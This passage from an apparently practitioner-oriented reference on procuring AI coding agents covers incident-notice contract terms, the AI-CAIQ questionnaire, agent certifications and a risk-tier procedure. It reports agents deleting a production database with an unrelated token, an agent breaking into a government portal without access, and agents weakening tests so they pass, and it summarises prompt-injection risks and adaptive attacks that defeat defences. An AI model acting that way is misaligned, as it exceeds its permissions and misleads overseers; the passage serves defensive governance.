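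Most of these duties require notice to regulators, and only a few entitle a coding agent's customer to notice from the vendor. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must notify that customer without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach. It must also help the customer meet its own reporting duties, as far as the vendor's information allows. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires notice to affected users. That duty probably covers agents that developers install on their machines, but a service that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud may fall outside the act.

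DORA also requires a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier to commit the supplier to helping when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price set in advance. A bank can cite this requirement if a vendor refuses to discuss incident terms, and other buyers can ask for the same clause.

### One theft and five clocks

Suppose an energy supplier covered by NIS2 uses a coding agent installed on its developers' laptops. The contract gives the vendor 48 hours to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An attacker exploits a flaw in the product and copies session transcripts that contain details of the supplier's household customers. The incident is serious enough to be reportable under every law that applies.

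| Time | Event | Clocks that start or end |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 am | The attacker copies the transcripts | None, because nobody knows |
| Tuesday 2 March, 10 am | The vendor establishes that attackers are exploiting the flaw and have taken transcripts | The vendor's contract clock and its Cyber Resilience Act clocks start |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10 am | | The vendor's early warning to the authorities is due |
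| Thursday 4 March, 10 am | The vendor tells the supplier, at the end of the 48 hours | The supplier's GDPR and NIS2 clocks start |
| Friday 5 March, 10 am | | The vendor's fuller notice and the supplier's NIS2 early warning are due |
| Sunday 7 March, 10 am | | The supplier's GDPR report and fuller NIS2 notice are due |

The vendor's slow notice doesn't by itself make the supplier's own notice late. European data protection authorities generally treat a company as aware of a breach at its vendor once the vendor has informed it. But by then the affected households have waited three days, and the attacker has had that time to use anything in the transcripts. A shorter contractual notice period is mainly meant to limit that harm, but it also leaves less room to argue about what the supplier should have noticed earlier.

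Reporting periods set in hours keep running over the weekend, so the supplier has to file two reports by Sunday morning, using facts that only the vendor has. A notice that reads "we are investigating a security event" would start those periods without giving the supplier much to report. The contract should therefore require every notice to include at least what happened, which data and accounts were affected, what the vendor still doesn't know and what the customer should do immediately.

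A bank in the same position would follow DORA's reporting rules instead of NIS2's. If it classified the incident as major at 2 pm on Thursday, its first notice would be due by 6 pm that day. A vendor that sends notices only by email to a purchasing manager could easily use up those four hours.

If the agent had deleted the supplier's customer database, the supplier would probably have noticed before the vendor did, and the supplier's reporting deadlines would have started then. Losing personal data can be a reportable breach under the GDPR even if nobody has stolen it. The vendor would have had no deadline to investigate or hand over its records, although the supplier might have needed them to complete its report.

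### Terms to ask for

The table below describes the gaps in the standard terms in plain language, where "you" is the vendor and "we" is the customer. A lawyer would need to fit the wording to the rest of the contract.

| Proposed term | Vendor's likely objection | Reasonable compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Tell us within 72 hours of learning that your agent took a harmful action outside its instructions or permissions, in our account or in a way that could affect us. | Agents make small mistakes constantly, and we can't see what happens on your machines. | Limit the duty to lost data, unauthorised access or a failed control, and to events the vendor knows about. |
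| Tell us within the same time if any of your agents enters our systems without permission, including during training. | That has nothing to do with the product you're buying. | Put it in a separate security clause that applies to both companies. |
| Call and email our named security contact until a person confirms receipt, and correct any error in a notice within 24 hours of finding it. | Early facts are uncertain, and corrections could be used against us. | Let the vendor mark facts as provisional, and agree that a notice is not an admission of fault. |
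| Give us 30 days' notice before a change lets the agent do more without a person's approval. | We release new versions every few days. | Apply the term only to defaults that loosen control, and let administrators keep the old setting for 30 days. |
| After an incident, preserve the session records, approval decisions, and model and product versions until we agree that you can delete them. | We have promised to delete customer data on a schedule. | Preserve only the sessions the customer identifies in writing, for up to a year. |
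| If a control you have promised fails, fix it or give us a workaround within seven days, whether or not you class it as a vulnerability. | We can't guarantee a repair date. | Accept a setting that disables the affected feature. |
| Accept a higher limit on liability if that failure causes our loss. | You chose the credential and the permissions. | Exclude losses the customer could have prevented with settings the vendor recommended in writing. |

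The second term comes from the Medicare breach. It is unusual, but if Services Australia had been an OpenAI customer with such a clause, it would have had a right to be told about the breach by 15 August. The vendor's objection isn't very convincing, since any company would want to know that a supplier had entered its systems.

The vendor's objection to the last term is much stronger. A customer that leaves an administrator's token on a laptop has created most of the risk, and a vendor charging a few hundred dollars a year per developer can't insure every database that developer can reach. If it had to, it would raise the price sharply or restrict the product until few people wanted it. It is fairer to hold the vendor responsible for its own controls. For example, if it promises that a sandbox blocks writes outside the project, but the sandbox fails to load and the agent runs anyway, the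 vendor should bear more of the loss.

A buyer with limited bargaining power should prioritize notice and evidence over compensation. They cost the vendor much less, and the customer needs them within hours, while a damages claim can take years. Requiring notice before permission defaults change would also cost the vendor little. Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators an email before it made auto mode their default, so a clause would only make an existing practice binding.

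A small company that accepts the terms online probably can't negotiate any of this. It can still subscribe to the vendor's security notices, export its own logs and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. It should also ask its insurer whether its cyber policy covers damage by an agent using valid credentials, because some policies may cover only attacks by outsiders. If the policy doesn't cover such damage and the vendor accepts no liability, the company should give the agent access only to data and systems the business could manage without.

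### Questions about incident terms

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| If your agent deletes our database with our credential, is that an incident under the contract? | The definition in the contract, and a written answer for each of the three incidents described above | "We notify customers of all data breaches." |
| How long do you have to tell us, which event starts the clock, and whom will you contact? | The notice clause, a test message to our security contact, and the dates of awareness and notice for a past incident | "We notify customers promptly." |
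| Which records will you preserve after an incident, for how long, and when can we have them? | A preservation clause, and the records from a practice incident | "We cooperate fully with investigations." |
| Which of availability, support response, incident notice and repair time do you promise for this product? | The clause and the remedy for each, on the plan we're buying | "We offer a 99.9% SLA." |
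| What is the most you would pay if a control you promised fails, and which losses are excluded? | The liability and indemnity clauses, applied to a worked example with our annual fees | "Our terms are standard for the industry." |

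## The AI-CAIQ questionnaire and certificates: what standard evidence shows about an agent

Few vendors have ready answers to questions as specific as those in the earlier sections, but a vendor can usually send a completed standard questionnaire and some certificates the same day. These documents are easy to get and help a buyer judge the vendor as a company, but they contain much less information about how its agent behaves.

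### Where the questionnaire comes from

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) in 2010 as a spreadsheet of yes-or-no questions that a customer or auditor could put to a cloud provider (Cloud Security Alliance, 2010). The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) extends the CAIQ to AI systems. It lists each control, asks whether the vendor complies, and leaves space to justify the answer and give evidence.

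The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) explains that the controls come from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue that draws on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls and 320 questions. The guidance covers five roles, including the model supplier, the application builder and the customer. A coding-agent vendor answers only for its own roles, so its form doesn't cover the customer's.

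The vendor normally fills in the form and can publish it in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* calls this Level 1 and says it involves no third-party audit. Vendors can add an automated check called Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade the answers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025). Because the model grades only written answers, it can flag a vague one but can't check whether a sandbox works.

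### What a "yes" would establish

The table lists the controls most relevant to this subject. They come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), except the last one, SEF-04, which comes from Bregkou's summary.

| Control | What it requires | What a "yes" would establish about a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| IAM-05, least privilege | Giving each account only the access it needs | The vendor limits access to its own systems. The agent may still use everything the developer's login opens. |
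| IAM-14, credentials | Managing credentials securely | The vendor protects the secrets it handles. Tokens already on the laptop are a separate matter. |
| IAM-15, authorisation | Verifying that access to data and functions is authorised | The product checks permissions in its own settings, but perhaps not what a customer's token permits elsewhere. |
| IAM-18, agent access | Restricting agents to the tools a task needs | Somebody can switch tools off. A shell, which most coding tasks need, can still run almost anything. |
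| I&S-05, environments | Separating production from other environments | The vendor separates its own environments. The customer has to separate the ones the agent works in. |
| AIS-11, agent boundaries | Establishing security boundaries for agents | Some boundary exists. It could be a sandbox or a written rule. |
| AIS-13, sandboxing | Running tools and plugins in isolation | A sandbox exists. It may be off by default or leave out some tools. |
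| AIS-15, prompt differentiation | Helping the model tell instructions from data | The vendor has a defence against prompt injection, with no stated success rate. |
| LOG-07, logging scope | Documenting which events to log | The vendor has a list, which the buyer should request. |
| LOG-15 and LOG-16, inputs and outputs | Logging what goes into and comes out of the model | The vendor records prompts and replies. Customers may not be able to get them. |
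| LOG-02 and LOG-10, log protection | Protecting logs from tampering and deletion | The vendor's central logs have some protection. A transcript on a laptop may have none. |
| SEF-04, incident testing | Testing the response to AI incidents | The vendor has rehearsed. It may not count a customer's deleted database as an incident. |

Most of these answers show only that a control exists. A buyer also needs to know whether it is on by default, what it leaves out and what happens when it fails. A vendor can explain this only in the space for justification, so the buyer should treat a "yes" with nothing written there as unanswered.

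### Would the questionnaire have caught PocketOS?

Suppose in April 2026 a vendor sold an agent that behaved like the one at PocketOS, which found an account-wide token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database. Could the vendor honestly have answered "yes" to every question in the table?

It almost certainly could. The vendor might have kept its own production systems separate, stored its own secrets in a vault, offered a sandbox and logged every prompt. None of that would have protected a token in PocketOS's files or prevented a deletion on Railway's servers. The defence against prompt injection would not have helped either, because nobody attacked the agent.

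The detailed guidelines address the problem more directly than the controls do. For AIS-11, they recommend defining each agent's boundaries by environment, with staging and production as separate examples, and testing whether those boundaries hold. A buyer who asked for the test results might have learned that the vendor left the boundary between staging and production to the customer. But a vendor can meet the one-line control, "Establish security boundaries for agents", by doing much less.

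The same questions would have revealed more about the other two companies. The IAM-15 guidelines call for permissions that customers can set by resource and by operation, such as read or write. Railway's tokens could be limited to a project but not to one kind of operation, so a careful answer from Railway would have exposed the gap. Under the IAM-14 guidelines, no one, including customers, should store credentials in plain text. PocketOS would probably have had to answer "no" after searching its own files. A buyer should therefore answer the credential and environment questions about its own deployment before sending them to anyone else.

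### What the certificates examine

Three kinds of outside assessment come up most often in sales to companies.

| | SOC 2 Type II report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The vendor's controls over a service, such as who can reach customer data | The vendor's system for managing AI: policies, responsibilities and risk reviews | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
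| Period | A past period, usually three to twelve months | Usually three years, with a check every year | One year, with technical retests every quarter |
| Testing | An auditor samples records to see whether the controls worked throughout the period | An auditor reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records | The scheme's owner attacks the agent in tests, and an auditor reviews the other evidence |
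| Main gap for a buyer | It doesn't test how the agent behaves | It doesn't set a pass mark for the agent | The vendor chooses which agent and tools to include |

A SOC 2 report usually lists controls that the auditor assumed the customer would operate, such as managing its own logins. With a coding agent, those controls may matter more than the vendor's, so a buyer short of time should read that list first.

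ISO/IEC 42001 leaves a lot of room for judgement. The IAF (2025), an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, calls the standard "intentionally general" and recommends pairing it with testable criteria where the risk is higher. For example, an auditor might confirm that a vendor reviews the risks before changing a default permission mode, but the certificate wouldn't show which default the vendor chose.

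AIUC-1 is much closer to what a buyer of a coding agent needs. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) writes that AIUC tests agents for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, among other failures. He works for Schellman, one of the scheme's auditors, and says the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

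The scheme has an obvious conflict of interest. According to Sigman, AIUC looks for gaps, helps the vendor close them and then runs the tests. Zeltser adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money because they would have to pay for the losses. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps and which losses the policy covers.

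The insurance could be worth more to a customer than the certificate. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that a policy from Lloyd's of London protects a certified agent's customers if the agent fails in one of the ways that AIUC-1 aims to rule out. Vendors' usual indemnities don't cover damage an agent causes, so the insurance could fill a large gap. A buyer can check whether the policy covers a deletion made with the customer's own credential, and up to what amount.

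The number of controls a certificate covers is a poor basis for choosing one. Bregkou finds that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of the Alliance's controls and AIUC-1 only 28%. But most of what AIUC-1 lacks is ordinary company security, such as locks on buildings and checks on staff, which it deliberately leaves to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. AIUC-1 is the only one of the three certificates that requires a test of whether an agent resists a planted instruction.

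### Who holds what, and for which product

A company's certificate covers only what is listed in its scope statement. The table shows evidence that the main vendors have published, along with the scope question a buyer still has to settle.

| Vendor and product | Evidence | Is the coding agent in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | SOC 2 report; ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Look for Claude Code by name, and for the program on the laptop as well as the cloud service |
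| OpenAI, Codex | The older cloud CAIQ | The listing names other products |
| GitHub, Copilot cloud agent | STAR for AI Level 2, held by its parent, Microsoft | Ask whether it extends to GitHub and to this agent |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | A SOC 2 Type II report that Cursor advertised in 2025 | Ask which company holds it now and whether it covers the renamed product |
| Lovable | AIUC-1 | Yes, but ask which version and tools |

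The Cloud Security Alliance announced Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in October 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) names the OpenAI API and three ChatGPT plans. Codex is available through ChatGPT plans, so some of the answers may apply to it, but a buyer can't assume they cover commands it runs on a developer's laptop.

Lovable (2026), whose platform builds applications from plain-language requests, said in July that it was the first coding-agent platform to earn AIUC-1. AIUC had extended the standard to coding agents only that spring, according to *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), which Lovable and AIUC wrote together. Lovable's certificate is the only one in the table that is clearly about a coding agent.

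The same Level 2 badge can represent different certificates. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced the level and named Microsoft among the first to reach it, companies needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A vendor can now qualify with ISO 27001 instead. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the certification, which makes a false listing harder, but the buyer still has to ask which certificate the vendor used.

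### Ranking the evidence

The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest as support for claims about how the agent will behave in the buyer's own deployment.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Strength | Weakness | Cost to a small buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | What the vendor is willing to say | It can address the buyer's exact question | Nobody has checked it | An email |
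| Documentation | How the vendor intends the product to work | It is specific enough to test | It may describe another version | A few hours of reading |
| Certificate or audit report | That an auditor examined certain controls | The auditor sees inside the vendor's company | The scope may omit the agent | An hour or two, and often a confidentiality agreement |
| Commissioned test | How the product did on a test the vendor paid for | The vendor can afford large samples | The vendor chooses the test and whether to publish it | Free to read |
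| Independent test | How the product did on a test the vendor didn't choose | It can expose failures the vendor didn't look for | The version or tasks may differ from the buyer's | Free to read, but too expensive to commission |
| The buyer's own pilot | Whether a control works with the buyer's settings | It tests the actual deployment | It is too small to reveal rare failures | One to several days of an engineer's time |

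Commissioned and independent tests can give very different results, as they did for Claude Code's classifier, largely because the independent tests used vaguer requests.

The pilot comes last in the table because it is the only evidence about the buyer's own machines, but it can easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 100, a pilot of 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing it (0.99²⁰). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Pilots are therefore best for testing enforced controls, where a few blocked write attempts are informative. For a classifier's error rate, a small buyer has to rely on published tests.

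For questions about the vendor's own company, a SOC 2 report is better evidence than a pilot. It can show whether the vendor removes a former employee's access on time, which a pilot can't.

### The case for a standard form

A standard questionnaire saves a lot of work. If each of a vendor's 1,000 customers sent its own 100 questions, the vendor would have to write 100,000 answers. With a standard questionnaire, it could answer 320 questions once and publish the answers. Even a five-person company that no vendor would negotiate with can read them for free.

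Standard questions also let a buyer compare vendors' answers and spot any vendor that has to answer "no", but vendors can give the same answer despite important differences. OpenAI and Anthropic could both answer "yes" to the question about sandboxing, although Codex's local sandbox is on by default and Claude Code's is off by default.

The more serious objection is that the answers go out of date. For example, an answer written on 1 July 2026 about Claude Code's default permission mode would have been wrong for Team customers about six weeks later. The Alliance's catalogue calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. Its guidelines add another after significant changes, but the vendor decides which changes are significant.

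The form also changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025) came out eight months before version 1.1. One registry entry, for a product called ClawSecure, shows a listing date in March 2026 and form version 1.0.2 (Cloud Security Alliance (2026)). A buyer would need to know the product's version as well as the form's.

An annual form is good enough for answers about staff vetting or the encryption of stored data, which may stay the same for years. Perhaps a dozen answers, about permission modes, sandboxes, classifiers and logs, change quickly.

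### Dated answers for a named version

For those dozen answers, a buyer can ask the vendor for a short record like this invented one.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a shell command write outside the project folder? |
| Answer | Not while the sandbox is on. It is off by default. |
| Product and version | Command-line agent 4.2.1 on macOS; Windows not tested |
| Settings | Sandbox required; retries outside it forbidden |
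| Evidence | The command and output of a failed write |
| Date and name | 1 December 2026, with the engineer responsible |
| Expiry | When the sandbox or its defaults change, or after 90 days |

Even a vendor that releases a new version every few days doesn't have to keep signing new answers, because most releases won't affect any of the dozen answers. Where an answer depends on a simple test, such as a blocked write, the vendor can run the test automatically on every release and publish the result for all its customers. The vendor would still do the work once for everyone, which is the main advantage of a standard form.

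The expiry line is the one to negotiate hardest. If the vendor had no duty to tell customers when an answer stops being true, the buyer would have to discover the change itself. A buyer that can't get this commitment can still record the version it tested and repeat its tests before installing a new one.

### Questions about standard evidence

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
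|---|---|---|
| Does this certificate or report cover the coding agent we're buying, including the program on our laptops? | The scope statement, with the product named | "Our company is certified." |
| For each "yes" about permissions, sandboxing and logs, is the control on by default, and what does it leave out? | The written justification, and a demonstration with default settings | "Yes, we comply with AIS-13." |
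| Who tested the agent, who paid, and which version and tools did they use? | The full report, including failed attempts, and the latest retest | "Independent experts red-team our agent." |
| Which controls did your auditor assume we would operate? | The list of customer controls in the SOC 2 report | "Security is a shared responsibility." |
| When did you last check each answer, and will you tell us when it stops being true? | A dated record for a named version, and a commitment to notify us | "We update our questionnaire every year." |

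## One product in three deployments: assigning a risk tier

Questionnaires and certificates describe a product, but two teams can run the same version with very different access. A company therefore has to grade each deployment separately by assigning it a *risk tier*, which determines the controls, logs and contract terms that the deployment needs.

### What the published schemes measure

The most detailed scheme is OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March and names the AIUC-1 certification scheme as a co-publisher. An assessor starts with a software flaw's score under CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, the power of its tools and its memory between sessions.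 OWASP combines the numbers as follows:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if nobody knows of one. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

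In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant towards wrong answers. The flaw scores only 2.1 under CVSS. The agent's ratings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, or "High". In such a case, OWASP advises limiting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw.

AIVSS grades flaws, so it can't grade a deployment that has none. At PocketOS, the token and the deletion request both worked as Railway had designed them, so an assessor would have had no CVSS score to start from.

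The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where an error could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. They also say the agent must not decide which actions need approval. But the agencies define no levels or thresholds, so two departments could follow the guidance and classify the same action differently.

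OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds the useful idea of a "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that can only open a pull request (a proposed code change) has a much smaller completed effect than one that can also merge it. OpenAI also asks how hard each effect is to reverse, but doesn't set levels either.

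Two rules of thumb address prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent, because an attacker who writes the content can then steal the data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

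In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's version because his own covers only data theft. In a later online discussion of the piece, he pointed out that Meta's diagram marks as safe an agent that has untrusted inputs and can change things, although such an agent can do harm without access to private data.

Both rules take about a minute to apply, but they cover only attacks. PocketOS's agent could access and change a sensitive system, but Crane's account mentions no untrusted content, so the deployment could have passed Meta's rule. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

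### A procedure for setting the tier

The procedure below is this reference's own and combines reversibility from the six agencies, the completed effect from OpenAI, and untrusted content from the two rules of thumb. Nobody has tested how well it predicts losses.

1. **List the permission scope.** Use the credential inventory from the PocketOS case. If the agent can release software, include everything the released software can reach.
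2. **Find the worst single action and its recovery time.** Ignore all controls at this stage. Treat a leak as irreversible, because changing a password doesn't bring back copied files.
3. **Record who approves the action.** An approval counts as an enforced control only if a server outside the agent's reach requires it and the approver isn't the person who started the agent. Approval prompts and action classifiers don't count.
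4. **Record which enforced controls would stop the action or speed up recovery.** Leave out written rules.
5. **Record exposure to untrusted content.** If outsiders can write anything the agent reads, consider what an attacker could do with the agent's access. If that is worse than the action from step 2, use it instead.
6. **Look up the tier.** Use the worst action and its recovery time in the table below.
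7. **Lower the tier only for an enforced control that the buyer has tested.** Cross out the action that the control stops, or correct its recovery time. Then look up the worst action that remains.

| What the worst action affects | The customer can reverse it within a day | Recovery is slower, needs another company or is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own task | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Internal systems or confidential information | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
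| Live services, customers or other outsiders | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

The final tier determines the minimum requirements.

| Tier | Permissions | Sandbox | Logs | Notice period | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short-lived token for one repository; the agent can only propose changes | A disposable container; listed network hosts only | The product's session log, kept for 30 days | The vendor's standard terms | Every year |
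| 2 | Credentials for one project; no production access | Blocks writes outside the project and to the agent's settings; listed hosts only; no commands run if it fails to start | Command, approver, result and versions, copied off the machine and kept for a year | 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware | Every six months |
| 3 | A separate identity for the agent; credentials that expire within hours | As Tier 2, in a virtual machine that the company rebuilds weekly; secrets supplied one task at a time | As Tier 2, plus prompts and tool results for 90 days | 48 hours from awareness, with a call to a named contact | Every three months |
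| 4 | As Tier 3, plus a second person's approval for deletions and permission changes, and a backup the agent can't reach | As Tier 3, with a new virtual machine for each run | As Tier 3, plus the hosting provider's records and someone on call who can stop the agent | 24 hours from awareness, with a call to a named contact | Every month |

The sandbox requirements for Tier 2 include the three controls that NVIDIA considers mandatory: limits on network connections, on writing outside the project and on changing the agent's configuration. Tiers 3 and 4 add some controls that NVIDIA only recommends. The time limits in both tables are judgements, so a hospital might replace "within a day" with "within an hour".

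Any control that lowered the tier also becomes a requirement, even if the table doesn't list it. A company that can't meet the requirements for its tier should reduce the agent's access until a lower tier applies. The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would probably rule out Tiers 3 and 4.

### Three deployments, step by step

Suppose a company runs the same version of one coding agent in three places.

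| Step | Disposable container | Developer's laptop | Production pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission scope | A public library's code; a token that can write to its repository; the code host and a package registry | Private code; internal credentials; a shared test database with invented records; the internet | Private code; a credential that releases new versions; everything the live service can reach, including customer records |
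| 2. Worst action and recovery | Publish a harmful version of the library; irreversible for anyone who runs it | Send private code and credentials to an outsider; irreversible | Release code that sends customer records to an outsider; irreversible |
| 3. Approver | A maintainer has to merge every change | An action classifier, which doesn't count | Nobody |
| 4. Enforced controls | The server refuses the agent's attempts to push to the main branch or publish a version | Commands can contact only internal servers; managed settings forbid connectors | The company can restore deleted records in four hours |
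| 5. Untrusted content | Public issues | Package documentation | Customers' bug reports |
| 6. Tier before controls | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7. Worst action left after testing | Open a useless proposal, which a maintainer closes in minutes | Delete the test database, which the team restored in three hours in a drill | The same leak of customer records |
| **Final tier** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Now remove one control from each deployment and repeat the last two steps.

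| Deployment | Control removed | Worst action now available | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container | The server's rules on pushing and publishing | Publish a harmful version | 4 |
| Developer's laptop | The network limit | Leak private code and credentials | 3 |
| Production pipeline | The four-hour restore | The same leak, with deletions now taking three days to repair | 4 |

The container deployment's tier depends heavily on the server's rules, even though it looks the safest. The container protects the company's own machines, but not those of strangers who install the library. Withdrawing a bad version wouldn't remove it from their machines, just as copies of the compromised Amazon Q extension stayed installed after AWS withdrew it. The company should run the test with the agent's own token, because an administrator's account may be exempt from the rules.

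The procedure also relies heavily on the maintainer's review. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them, and recommends automated checks that flag such changes. It also suggests requiring particular reviewers for sensitive files such as build scripts. Without these measures, a maintainer could easily approve a harmful change, and Tier 1 would understate the risk.

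The network limit lowers the laptop deployment's risk by one tier, so a developer who turns it off for an afternoon to install a tool puts the deployment back in Tier 3. The company could avoid this by adding the tool to its internal package server. Developers also have to use the sandbox to run code the agent wrote, or a script could send out the private code later.

In the pipeline deployment, narrowing the agent's own database login would do little to reduce the risk, because the agent can release code that runs with the live service's access. The tested restore moves accidental deletion from Tier 4 to Tier 3, but no restore can reverse a leak. Removing the restore would leave the deployment's tier unchanged, even though the company would be much worse off. A company should therefore record the recovery time of each serious action alongside the tier.

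The company could lower the pipeline's tier by moving the release credential to a separate job that runs only after a person approves the release. The agent's worst action would then be leaking private code, which is Tier 3, and a tested network limit could lower the tier further. However, the company could no longer release software unattended.

Another approach Meta suggests for an internal coding agent with production access is to filter out content from untrusted authors. This would make an attack on the pipeline less likely, but the agent could still release a harmful change by mistake.

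### Scoring PocketOS

PocketOS would have been in Tier 4 the day before the deletion. The worst action its agent could take was to delete the production volume, which only Railway could reverse. No enforced control would have stopped the deletion, so there was no reason to lower the tier.

If PocketOS had overlooked the account token and considered only the staging environment, it would have arrived at Tier 2.

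Railway's 48-hour deletion delay would let PocketOS restore the volume itself, and if a test restore succeeded, deleting the volume would move to Tier 3. But PocketOS would have to check everything else the token could do before lowering the tier of the whole deployment. Replacing the token with one for staging would bring the deployment down to Tier 2.

This is a weak check, because the procedure was written with PocketOS in mind. A better check would have people who don't know the outcomes score a mix of deployments, some of which later had incidents.

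### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. These ratings are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but it may be two or a thousand times as bad.

The choice of numbers can therefore determine which risk ranks first. In the last column of the table below, the top impact rating is 10 instead of 5, but the order of the ratings and the agent itself are the same.

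| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Score if the top impact is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the test servers | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| The agent deletes the live database | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

With the first set of numbers, the company would fix the test servers before protecting its live database.

OWASP recognises part of this problem. It tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. But the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies ordinal ratings. Removing an agent's long-term memory lowers the total as much as removing its access to production tools, even though removing the tool access would usually matter far more.

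The mitigation factor has a similar weakness, because every strong control earns the same reduction, whether it rules out the worst outcome or only makes it somewhat harder. With strong controls, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is only "Medium". In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems, and the score is 9.9. Strong controls would reduce it to 6.6. OWASP requires evidence that the controls work and calls 0.67 provisional.

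A lookup table is safer because a good rating for one thing can't cancel a bad rating for another. Each cell is a judgement that a manager can read and dispute. The table is cruder, though, because a deployment that takes 23 hours to recover can get a lower tier than one that takes 25, although they are almost the same. OWASP's team is also developing decision trees to use alongside its scores, which would also prevent good ratings from cancelling bad ones.

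### The case for weighing likelihood more

A company could reasonably object that the procedure ignores how often agents cause harm. Some of its engineers can delete the production database too, and the company trusts them because they almost never do. If a new model makes serious mistakes a tenth as often as the old one, its tier stays the same, so a vendor gets no credit for a safer product. Strict controls also reduce how much work agents complete.

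The procedure also relies on a judgement about likelihood. It counts only the access that a company has given the agent or left within its reach, which assumes that break-ins are rare enough to ignore. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without anyone giving it access, and the assumption may become harder to defend as models get better at hacking. However, counting possible break-ins would put almost every agent with an open internet connection in Tier 4.

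The objection is strongest for accidents. An agent's accident rate should be fairly stable for a given version and type of work, so a company could in principle measure it and compare products.

Attack rates are much less reliable because attackers adapt. Willison reports that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In their original evaluations, most of these defences stopped almost every attack. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

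The 720 failed attacks in the test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned don't show what a persistent attacker could do. Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

Incident rates could settle much of the disagreement about accidents, but calculating them requires the total number of sessions. Anthropic has published the share of flagged sessions that included serious harm, which doesn't show how common such harm is across all sessions. A useful dataset would give the number of sessions, the number of serious losses and the size of each loss for every product version, permission mode and level of access. Someone other than the vendor would check it.

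A single company is unlikely to collect enough data. Suppose 200 developers each run ten sessions a day for 250 working days, or 500,000 sessions a year. To show with 95% confidence that serious losses happen less than once a year, the company would need about 1.5 million sessions without a serious loss. That would take three years, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then. Vendors could pool results from many customers and get an answer within weeks.

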